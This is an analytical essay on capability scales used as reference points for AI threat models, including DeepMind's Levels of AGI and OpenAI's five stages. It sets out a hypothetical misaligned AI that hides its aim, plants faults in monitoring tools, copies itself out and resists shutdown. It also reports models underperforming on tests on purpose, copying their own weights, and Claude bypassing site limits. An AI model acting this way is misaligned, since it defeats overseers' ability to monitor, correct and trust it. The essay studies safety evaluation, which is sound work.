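# Capability levels for AI threat models: the scales in use and how well they work

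## What a capability prerequisite is and what a good scale must do

In AI safety, a threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could cause a catastrophe. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for companies that build general-purpose AI, calls the process of developing these accounts "risk modelling" because "threat model" has its own specific meaning in cybersecurity. Many of the most serious threat models concern misalignment, which Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), defines as cases in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent.

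Every such account assumes the AI can do certain things. For example, an AI that cannot tell a test from real use cannot save its bad behavior for real use. A capability prerequisite is an ability that a step of the threat model requires. Some authors, such as Joe Carlsmith, define the dangerous kind of AI by the abilities their argument requires. Most people instead use a shorthand, such as "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence", or a level on a published scale like Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI. This shorthand serves as a reference point, a capability level at which people expect the threat model to start to apply.

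Developers must prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence that any AI can cause them, which Shah and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. A stated prerequisite gives developers something to test for in the meantime. If a model lacks an ability that the threat requires, the developer can argue on that ground alone that the model is safe, which Shah and colleagues call an inability safety case. They describe it for misuse by people, which is also where company safety frameworks most often set capability thresholds. The same argument applies to a misaligned AI, though such an AI might fail the test on purpose.

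### An example in four steps

Suppose an AI company uses one of its own models throughout its research. The model writes code, runs experiments and reviews the work of other models. Training has left it with an aim that nobody intended, and it hides this aim from the staff. It then sabotages research that might expose or correct the aim, for instance by planting subtle faults in monitoring tools. Later it copies itself to computers outside the company and gains money and computing power, and people try to stop it but fail.

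| Step | What the AI does | Abilities it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Conceal | Behaves as its developers wish whenever they might be checking | Recognizing tests, deceiving people, avoiding monitors |
| Sabotage | Weakens safety research while its own work looks sound | Skill in AI research, enough to place faults where reviewers miss them |
| Spread | Copies itself to outside machines and keeps them running | Hacking, replication, long stretches of work without human help |
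| Prevail | Defeats attempts to shut it down | Strategy, persuasion, cyber attack and defense, all measured against the opposition |

Most of these abilities also appear in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which lists seven that are relevant to loss of control: agentic capabilities, deception, theory of mind, situational awareness, oversight evasion, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. It defines them only by a system's observable outputs and their effects, so "deception" implies nothing about whether the AI has experiences. Experts disagree about which combination of abilities an AI would need to cause a loss of control, and how much of each.

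### Capability, propensity and affordance

A capability is something a system is able to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes one philosophical account from Harding and Sharadin, in which a system has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it tried. A propensity is what the system tends to do. An affordance is something people give the system, such as a tool, a password or permission to spend money. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists the three separately, with evading human oversight under capabilities, a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways under propensities, and access to computing power under affordances.

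Confusing capability with propensity leads to mistakes. Evaluators might give a model an opportunity to deceive them, see it stay honest, and report that it cannot deceive, when they have only measured its propensity in one setting. The same confusion can make a model look weaker than it is on capability tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on such tests after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions.

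Affordances can also make a model seem more or less capable than it is. A company's customer service chatbot may never have copied itself anywhere only because it has no access to a server. The same model might behave quite differently with an account at a cloud computing provider, so the company could underestimate what it can do. In one laboratory study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, a model that had the opportunity copied what researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. This is evidence that the model can copy itself when it has access, but much weaker evidence that it could break out of a secure company network.

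Even specialists don't always distinguish capabilities from propensities. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that threat models treat as necessary for loss of control. In their summary, they call strategic deception and autonomous replication "dangerous propensities" in one paragraph and "dangerous capabilities" in the next. They also list persuasion, which is an ability, alongside reward hacking, the habit of exploiting loopholes in a scoring system, which is at least partly a tendency. This may matter little in a review of evidence, but a capability scale has to keep the two separate, because an AI can move up the scale without becoming more inclined to cause harm.

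The boundary between ability and affordance also depends partly on convention. Much of what a current AI can do depends on its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. A better harness can raise performance without any change to the model. The usual solution is to assign the level to the model and harness together, and to specify the harness.

### Necessary and sufficient levels

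A capability level is necessary for a threat model if no AI below it could carry out the steps. It is sufficient if every AI at or above it could carry them out, given the aim and the access. No capability level is sufficient for catastrophe by itself, because the AI must also have that aim and access. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control requires enough capability, a harmful propensity, and a deployment that gives the system an opportunity to act on it.

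A little notation helps to show where scales go wrong. Let r₁ to r₄ stand for the ability that conceal, sabotage, spread and prevail each require, and c₁ to c₄ for what a particular AI has. The example works only if cᵢ ≥ rᵢ for all four steps. A scale squeezes the four values of c into a single level L. Some level ℓ is then necessary if every AI that meets all four requirements has L ≥ ℓ, and sufficient if every AI with L ≥ ℓ meets all four. On most scales these are two different levels, and for an AI between them the scale settles nothing. (The picture is simplified. An exceptional hacker might need less skill at deception, so the requirements can trade off against one another.)

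Sabotaging research probably takes at least the coding skill of a professional engineer, so that level is plausibly necessary. It is a mistake to treat it as sufficient for the whole threat model, because an AI that codes that well may still be very bad at hiding from a monitor. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, would presumably be sufficient for all four steps. But it may not be necessary, since an AI with outstanding research and hacking skills and mediocre abilities elsewhere might manage them too. Treating a sufficient level as necessary seems the more harmful mistake, because it leads people to put off safeguards.

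Reference points can also simply define what a plan covers. Shah and colleagues plan for AI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave new risks from superintelligence to future work. This scope does not imply that weaker systems are harmless.

### Five tests for a scale

A scale that is to serve as a reference point for threat models should pass five tests.

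1. Evaluators can detect the level before the harm. Holden Karnofsky, in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), builds safety policy around a "tripwire capability", an ability whose appearance triggers further safeguards. A tripwire is useful only if the AI reaches it some time before the damage. "AI that can defeat every attempt to shut it down" fails badly here, because the first convincing demonstration would be the catastrophe. Slow research causes a milder version of the problem. The review by Uuk and colleagues dates from October 2026 and covers systems available up to mid-2025.

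2. The level tracks the abilities that the threat needs. A high score on an examination in chemistry is poor evidence that an AI could hide a fault in a monitoring tool. The test has to be applied step by step, since a scale may follow the skills behind sabotage closely and those behind concealment hardly at all.

3. The level depends little on outside facts, such as how quickly businesses adopt AI. Ryan Greenblatt (2024), in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, gives this as his reason for measuring how much AI speeds up the labor of AI researchers and leaving aside how much faster AI progress becomes overall. Progress also depends on computing power, and people disagree about how tight that limit is. By his rough estimate, an AI worth a threefold speedup of labor would make overall progress anywhere from 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast, depending on the limit.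 One and the same AI would sit at different points on the progress scale.

4. The definition states the resources allowed: how much money, time and inference compute (the computing power spent on running a trained model), how many copies, which harness. The claim that an AI can break into a bank means one thing at a cost of ten dollars and another at ten million. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same point about experiments on dangerous abilities, whose results hold under particular conditions of model, harness, environment, task and budget.

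5. Two informed judges would agree on whether an AI has reached the level. Greenblatt avoids purely qualitative descriptions, such as "as smart as a junior engineer", because people already disagree radically about them. Formal scoring reduces the problem without removing it. In the review by Uuk and colleagues, three authors rated each study separately and settled differences by majority vote. Their verdict on the evidence for situational awareness, an AI's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, was "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring of the same studies turned it into "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have turned it into "weakly plausible".

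### Why the tests pull against each other

In practice, changing a scale to do better on one of the five tests tends to make it do worse on another.

The sharpest conflict is between relevance and early detection. Any laboratory can run a fixed set of artificial tasks early and often, and two judges will agree on the score. But the closer an experiment comes to the real threat, the more dangerous it is to run. A fully realistic test of whether a model can spread would release a capable model onto real servers. Uuk and colleagues found no study with high external validity, the degree to which results carry over to real use, and they suspect that responsible research can never achieve it for the most dangerous properties. If they are right, weak evidence may reflect limits on what can be tested responsibly, and evaluators should be cautious about concluding from it that a model lacks the ability.

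Greenblatt's own measure shows how relevance and agreement can conflict. A reader pointed out that AI companies already use older models to generate and grade training data, and asked whether those models would count as large accelerators of research. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees do or would typically do, and conceded that this made the definition less precise. A narrower definition can also miss what people are worried about. The reader suggested that an AI might score low on ordinary staff work and still be so good at mass-producing training environments that it set off runaway progress, though the reader thought this unlikely in the near term.

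Keeping a scale independent of outside facts also has a drawback, because the threat depends on those facts. Whether an AI would prevail depends on who is trying to stop it, and an AI needs less capability to spread when a company's security is careless. A scale that leaves out these facts can't show whether the fourth step would succeed. But if it includes them, the AI's rating may rise after a company dismisses its security team, even though the AI hasn't changed.

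Each resource condition added to a level's definition makes the definition longer and harder to use in conversation. A result at one budget also doesn't show what the same model would do with a thousand times as much, so evaluators who test only at a modest budget may miss a level that a user with a larger budget can already reach.

### What is at stake: the case of "AGI"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Researchers coined the term in the early 2000s to contrast such a system with the "narrow" AI of the day, which could do one thing, such as filter spam. Many definitions have appeared since. Helen Toner's *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026) collects several, including OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and one from the AI researcher François Chollet,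 based on how efficiently a system picks up new skills outside its training data. The differences hardly mattered while AI was far from meeting any of these definitions. Today's systems meet some but not others, and Toner notes that serious people have declared AGI achieved while others put it a decade or more away. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls the result an "illusion of consensus", because people seem to agree when they use the same term but mean different things by it.

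Two people can seem to disagree about the four-step example because they use "AGI" to mean different things. One might say that AGI has existed since 2025 and nobody has lost control of anything, so the threat is overblown. This person means something like o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with access to tools. The other might say that AGI could carry out all four steps and the danger is grave, meaning AI that could run civilization without any humans. (Toner mentions both uses.) If asked about each system by description, they would agree that o3 could not have held off a determined effort to shut it down, and that an AI able to run power stations, chip factories and armies unaided could. A legislator who heard only the original argument would learn that two experts disagree about the risk, but nothing about either system.

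Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world radically. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect slower change, of the kind electricity brought. They also argued, in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for safety. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two groups agreed to define "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything humans can do, faster and more cheaply. Using this definition, both accepted that AI below this level is broadly a normal technology, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade.

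The two groups still disagreed. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think it more likely than not that AI companies will automate AI research and reach superintelligence within the decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect strong AGI to require long feedback from the real world, so they doubt that anyone can build it in a laboratory. They also regard any notion of AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. On that view, no definition of AGI can fully meet the third test.

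## Google DeepMind's grid of performance and generality

In November 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single label "AGI" with a series of levels. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates an AI system on how well it does its tasks compared with people, and on how wide a range of tasks it can do. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of the first people to use the term AGI, is a co-author. The researchers presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. They offer the levels partly as a framework for assessing risk, so it is fair to test how well the levels serve that purpose.

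### Six principles

Morris and colleagues studied nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew from them six principles for a good definition. The grid is based on two of these. A definition should cover both performance and generality, because people don't use "AGI" to mean a system that does many things badly or one that only plays superb chess. It should also mark stages on the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

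The other four principles concern measurement. A definition should be based on what a system can do, not how it does it, so a system can qualify without being conscious or thinking as people do. It should cover cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or recognizing when to ask for help, but not physical work such as carpentry. It should depend on potential, so a system able to do the work qualifies even if nobody has deployed it. The tests should have ecological validity, meaning they resemble work that people value outside the laboratory.

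### The levels

The grid has rows for levels of performance and columns for narrow and general systems. Narrow systems handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. Morris and colleagues assigned the ratings below, and AI has advanced a great deal since they made most of them.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
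|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through an online marketplace |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and similar chatbots |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
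| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | The protein-structure program AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None yet; this cell is artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

Earlier versions of the paper call Level 4 "Virtuoso", and some later writers kept that name. The 2025 revision uses "Exceptional", as does DeepMind's safety plan of that year.

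Every general system from Level 1 upward counts as some grade of AGI, so whether a system "is AGI" depends on which level is meant. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI comes closest to what most earlier writers had in mind. A general system's level describes its performance on most tasks, so a Competent AGI might be Expert or even Superhuman at a few.

### Autonomy and risk

A more capable system can work with less supervision, but people still decide how much supervision to give it, so Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale. They give the example of a car that can drive itself anywhere, which a learner taking a driving test would still have to drive by hand. Autonomy in this sense is largely an affordance, since designers and users can change it without changing the model.

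| Autonomy level | Division of work | AI likely to make it workable | Examples of new risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | None | None beyond those that exist already |
| 1: Tool | The human controls the task and automates small parts | Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of industries |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert Narrow AI, Emerging AGI | Excessive trust, radicalization, targeted manipulation |
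| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals | Expert Narrow AI, Competent AGI | Emotional attachment to AI, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the human guides it or does parts of the task | Expert AGI | Mass loss of jobs, widespread ennui |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI, ASI | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Morris and colleagues also connect risk to the AGI levels. Below Expert AGI, they expect risks to come more from what people do, including misuse and accidents. At Expert AGI, they expect economic disruption but also a reduction in some risks, because such a capable system makes fewer simple mistakes. They expect many of the concerns about existential risk to emerge at Exceptional AGI and ASI. Their example is an AI that outperforms its human operators on a broad range of tasks and deceives them to achieve a badly specified goal.

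This makes Exceptional AGI an obvious reference point for threat models of misaligned AI. How useful it is depends on whether people can tell when a system has reached that level.

### Rating an invented system

Clerk is a hypothetical office assistant built from a language model, a web browser and an email account. To place it on the grid, testers must first decide whether it is narrow or general. They could call it narrow if they consider office work a clearly scoped set of tasks. But Clerk can also write programs and interpret medical notes, so in this example they call it general.

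Next they need a set of tasks and, for each task, a group of skilled adults to compare Clerk with. Suppose they choose ten tasks and get these results.

| Task | Clerk's percentile among skilled adults |
|---|---|
| Write a program from a specification | 99 |
| Solve an unfamiliar mathematics problem | 97 |
| Translate a contract | 95 |
| Summarize a long report | 93 |
| Write a persuasive letter | 91 |
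| Suggest a diagnosis from written notes | 90 |
| Plan a team's schedule | 60 |
| Negotiate a price | 55 |
| Learn new software from its manual | 40 |
| Recognize when to ask for help | 20 |

The testers now have to turn ten numbers into one level. In the table, Clerk reaches at least the 50th percentile on 80% of tasks, the 90th on 60% and the 99th on 10%. To have a level, Clerk must reach that level's percentile on a required share of tasks. If "most tasks" means more than half, Clerk is an Expert AGI, because it reaches the 90th percentile on 60% of them. If the required share is 80%, Clerk is only a Competent AGI. If it is 90%, Clerk is an Emerging AGI, assuming that it at least matches an unskilled person on every task.

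The same results therefore support three different levels, and the choice of level affects how a company would classify Clerk's risks. Morris and colleagues expect dangers below Expert AGI to come mainly from people's actions, so a company using the strictest rule could classify Clerk's risks as misuse and accidents. Under the loosest rule, Clerk would be one level below the point where existential risk becomes a concern.

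The choice of tasks matters too. If the testers decide that learning software and asking for help are too hard to score, and drop them, S(50) rises to 1 and Clerk becomes a Competent AGI even at s = 0.9. Testers may also disagree about the comparison groups. Clerk might be at the 95th percentile for translation among everyone who speaks both languages, but only at the 70th among professional translators. Its letters might drop from the 91st percentile to the 65th if the testers compare it with professional fundraisers instead of literate adults. With both changes, S(90) falls to 0.4 and Clerk is no longer an Expert AGI under any of the three rules.

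Finally, the testers have to decide who operates Clerk during the test. Morris and colleagues, for example, rate DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory but think it may be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that get its best results. The higher rating is usually more relevant for a threat model, since a misaligned AI does not depend on an ordinary user's prompts.

### How many tasks are "most"?

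Morris and colleagues openly leave undecided which tasks to include, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as metacognitive tasks, should be compulsory. Their comments on the share suggest different thresholds. They write that showing a system is not an AGI at a given level only requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Read strictly, this means that failing one such task would be enough to rule a system out. Yet they also say that passing the majority of a future benchmark would be good enough for practical purposes, and then that the required share will probably be very high but below 100 percent, because individual people are generally intelligent and still fail at some things.

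Perhaps these remarks can be reconciled by allowing a system to fail at rare, specialized tasks but not at ordinary ones. Morris and colleagues come close to this when they suggest that the failures testers haven't found will eventually be too unusual to matter. But somebody has to decide which tasks are ordinary, and Clerk's level depends on the answer. Most office workers can learn new software from a manual, and Clerk is worse at this than the typical skilled adult.

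*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) shows what an explicit rule might look like. It sorts tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and takes an agent's worst result in each family under fixed resources. To reach level ℓ, the agent's worst result F(f) in every family f must meet the threshold for that family and level, F(f) ≥ θ(f, ℓ). The agent must also meet requirements on how well its performance holds up when the tests change. Two judges could still disagree about the tests and thresholds, but if they accepted both, they would agree on the level.

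A strict rule, which requires more tasks, brings a level closer to being sufficient for a threat model but further from being necessary, because a dangerous system can miss the level by failing an irrelevant task. For example, Clerk might program well enough to plant a fault in a monitoring tool but be kept at a lower level by its weak scheduling. A loose rule includes more of the dangerous systems, but also many that could not carry out the threat.

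Some failures that lower a system's level may make it more dangerous. Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask for help as an ability and say it supports alignment. An AI that lacks it will keep going when it should stop and consult someone. Clerk's score of 20 on that task counts against its AGI level, but the low score is not evidence that Clerk is safe.

Uneven profiles like Clerk's are normal. Morris and colleagues expect them, and note that an Emerging AGI may perform at Level 2 or 3 on some tasks. A threat model that requires only those tasks could apply to a system well before you would expect from its overall level.

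### The limits of human percentiles

Percentiles are easier to understand than raw scores. Most people have some idea of what it means to be better than 90 percent of accountants, while far fewer could interpret a raw score on an accounting test. But a percentile is a rank within a group of people, so it depends on who is in the group.

The group that counts as "skilled adults" differs from task to task. Morris and colleagues would compare an AI's English writing only with adults who are literate and fluent in English, a group of more than a billion people. For diagnosis, the natural comparison is with doctors, who have years of training. The grid labels the 90th percentile of either group "Expert", though that may be a modest standard for writing and a very high one for diagnosis. For some of the abilities that matter most to threat models, the right group is hard to identify. The adults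 skilled at deceiving an employer over several months might be spies or fraudsters, who are hard to recruit for a study.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, makes a broader complaint about definitions of this kind. A claim that AI is better than the average human at cognitive tasks leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort each side may use. These unstated choices largely determine the verdict. Morris and colleagues raise one of them, whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, it makes sense to compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids. But if people may use the latest AI, an AI's level also depends on their software, and its percentile can fall simply because they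 bought something better.

High percentiles are also hard to measure. Suppose an AI is at the 98th percentile, just short of Exceptional. If it is tested against 100 randomly chosen skilled adults, the chance that it beats all of them is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. Beating all 100 is therefore weak evidence that an AI is at the 99th percentile, and recruiting 100 skilled people for each of several hundred tasks would already be very expensive. Long tasks would add to the expense, because each person might need weeks.

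Percentiles don't measure how far apart performers are. A small improvement could move an AI from the 50th percentile to the 99th in a field where skilled people perform almost equally well, but the same move could take an enormous improvement in a field with a few extraordinary performers. A threat model usually depends on absolute performance. For example, an intruder has to be good enough to get past a particular company's defenses, and its rank among hackers is only a rough guide to whether it is.

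The scale does not distinguish between systems that are better than the best human. An AI slightly better than the best person at every task is Level 5, and so is one a thousand times better. The difference could decide whether the AI can defeat attempts to shut it down, which is the fourth step of the earlier example. It would face companies and governments with thousands of specialists, and being slightly better than the best individual hacker may not be enough against them. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) sets a higher bar for superintelligence by comparing it with groups of experts. Morris and colleagues also imagine that an ASI might have abilities no human has, such as communicating with animals. Every human scores zero on such tasks, so any AI that can do them, even badly, is superhuman.

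The percentiles still work as rough descriptions. "Around the level of a good professional" is useful in conversation, and people using the grid have to specify both how well a system performs and on how wide a range of tasks. The percentiles become a problem when a company's safeguards depend on whether a system has passed the 99th percentile.

### Misalignment below full autonomy

The autonomy table lists misalignment only at Level 5, full autonomy, which Morris and colleagues expect to become workable only with Exceptional AGI or ASI. A reader who took the table as a timetable would conclude that misaligned behavior will not be a practical concern until AI matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults on most tasks.

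Events have not followed that order. The AI company Anthropic tests its Claude models, and uses them internally, as agents that act on websites and other software. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four kinds of action that the company's staff had not intended. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

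Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in the cases it had identified, and considered them much less severe than security incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year. It called Claude's actions in those earlier incidents "misaligned" but narrow in scope, since the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given and never tried to hide evidence. Nothing in either account resembles an AI deceiving its operators in pursuit of a long-term plan.

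Still, Legg, one of the grid's creators, would presumably place the systems that showed the behavior below Exceptional AGI. In September 2026, he said it was too early to declare AGI achieved, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

It is harder to say how autonomous Claude was. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found that people now use "agent" for anything from a system that calls a tool to one that pursues a multi-step goal by itself. Morris and colleagues reserve the word for full autonomy (Level 5). Either Claude was working below Level 5, which means misaligned actions occur at lower autonomy levels, or it was fully autonomous, which means companies give systems full autonomy before those systems reach Exceptional AGI. In both cases, Exceptional AGI is too late to start watching for misaligned behavior.

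Morris and colleagues could reasonably reply that the table gives examples of risks, not a complete list, and that "workable" means people could deploy AI successfully in that role. Their description of full autonomy also assumes an AI that stays aligned without continuous oversight and consults people when needed. By that standard, Anthropic's agents were not ready for the freedom they had. This reply resolves the contradiction but makes the table less useful as a warning. Companies deploy AI before autonomy works perfectly, and mistakes of this kind are likely while AI is good enough to use but not good enough to trust.

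*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic's remedy was to cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This reduced the opportunity for harm without changing Claude's position on the grid, which supports the decision to keep autonomy separate from capability, whatever one thinks of the risks listed beside each level.

### What the authors can say in defense

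The grid's greatest strength for threat modeling is probably its emphasis on potential over deployment, which lets a developer rate a model before release instead of waiting for wide use. Morris and colleagues also lean toward including dangerous skills, such as deception and persuasion, in a future benchmark, with tests in sealed environments. They admit that a public version could help malicious people train AI for those skills. They suggest matching some items to the danger levels in Anthropic's safety policy, which would link the grid to specific safeguards. Such items would weaken many of the objections above, though the threat assessment would then depend mostly on those items.

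"Levels of AGI" describes a path rather than a single endpoint, which also has merit. A single threshold makes it easy to ignore everything that happens before it. With several levels, a government can prepare for job losses at one level and loss of control at another, and can notice if AI is moving between levels faster than regulation can follow.

Morris and colleagues think the missing task list is a job for many institutions and disciplines. No fixed list could cover everything a general system might do, so they want a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. This is sensible for measuring generality over decades but suits a tripwire less well, because a system's level could change when testers add a task, even if the system itself hasn't changed. DeepMind researchers have since taken up the measurement problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which describes the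 original levels as a first step.

### Five degrees of generality

The grid divides performance into several levels but generality into only two, "narrow" and "general". AlphaGo and a self-driving taxi both count as narrow, though driving involves many more kinds of decision than Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees, and that people need to know how general an agent is to forecast its effects. They propose five degrees of generality above zero.

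| Degree | What the agent can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | A Waymo self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

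They grade three other properties separately: autonomy, the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue, and efficacy. Efficacy covers how much an agent can affect its environment and how much that environment matters. An agent with limited powers over physical objects gets the same efficacy grade, E.3, as one with complete control of a simulation. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy grade, A.3, but AlphaGo gets E.1 because it can affect only a game of Go, while Claude with tools gets E.3. Separating autonomy from efficacy is helpful for threat models, because an AI can act without supervision and still have no means of doing harm. However, the efficacy grade combines an agent's ability with what its deployment allows it to do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that one model's profile can vary hugely with its tools and surroundings, so the grade describes a particular deployment.

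The finer scale separates narrow systems well, but it does less to separate the general systems that concern people worried about misalignment. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both G.3, and they differ only in the other three grades. The scale also has no percentiles. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel refer to "mastery" and to operating successfully without saying how good an agent must be, so a developer would still need a separate performance scale. G.4 has the same problem as "most tasks", because the grade depends on how domains are counted. Someone who counts law, medicine and accounting as three domains could find that an agent has mastered the majority, while someone who counts them all as "reasoning about documents" could grade the same agent G.3.

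## OpenAI's five stages and other levels named after roles

OpenAI's scale has five stages, most of them named after a kind of worker or workplace. It has no percentiles or grades of generality. The company's leaders showed it to staff at a meeting in July 2024, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* made it public two days later. OpenAI considered it a work in progress and expected feedback from employees, investors and its board. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists the one-line definitions from a company document, some of which are looser than Bloomberg's descriptions.

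| Stage | OpenAI's one-line definition | Bloomberg's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Talks with people in everyday language |
| 2: Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3: Agents | Systems that can take actions | Acts on a user's behalf for several days |
| 4: Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Comes up with new innovations |
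| 5: Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | Does the work of an organization |

The differences in wording matter most at the third and fourth stages, where a system could meet one wording and fall well short of the other. A program that books a restaurant table takes actions, but few people would let it work unattended for several days. Similarly, a laboratory assistant who washes the glassware arguably aids in invention without inventing anything.

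### How OpenAI's leaders have used the stages

In July 2024, OpenAI's executives placed the company at the first stage and close to the second. In a talk that September, chief executive Sam Altman treated o1, a new model that works through a problem before answering, as having reached the second stage. He expected it to lead quickly to the third stage, agents, according to Maginative's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path*. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is upgrading itself* reported that he expected agents to lead in turn to systems that innovate.

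Altman also used the stages to avoid arguing about AGI. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold* quotes him calling AGI "a very sloppy term" in a January 2025 interview. He said each of the five levels would count as AGI to some people, and he hoped the levels would give "more specific grounding" about progress. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, complained that neither AGI nor superintelligence appears on the scale, although OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity and its charter defines the term. Leaving out "AGI" matters little for threat models, because including it would have caused confusion.

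### The research intern and the AI researcher

By October 2025, Altman was naming OpenAI's targets after jobs in its own research department. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reported that he called the term AGI "hugely overloaded" in a livestream and said the company would aim for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. An "intern-level" research assistant would come first, by September 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him describing both dates as plausible.

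OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, that it had met the intern target by its own measurements. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman repeated the announcement at a developer conference on September 29. His colleague Tejal Patwardhan added that OpenAI's models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks without human help, according to Constantin's *'We now have an AI research intern'* (2026).

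The intern still needed a lot of help. OpenAI found that, over the six months before the announcement, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that, in November, the company said agents finished 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

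None of this refutes the announcement, since human interns also need help and aren't expected to finish everything. But OpenAI's definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on help, so a system that finished a tenth of its assignments might qualify. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. In July, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. If "intern-level" means that a manager would prefer the AI to an intern, which is another reasonable criterion, Brown's answer suggests that OpenAI had already reached it two months before the announcement.

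"Researcher" is vaguer still. According to The Decoder, the target in March 2026 was a system of many agents that could independently tackle complex problems in mathematics, physics, biology and chemistry. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as speaking that month of "a whole research lab in a data center", which sounds more like the fifth stage than like one researcher. By September, OpenAI was describing a system that would work on deep learning and alignment under human supervision. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) interpreted the target as a system that sets its own research questions and needs less supervision. In March 2028, two informed judges could easily disagree about whether OpenAI had succeeded.

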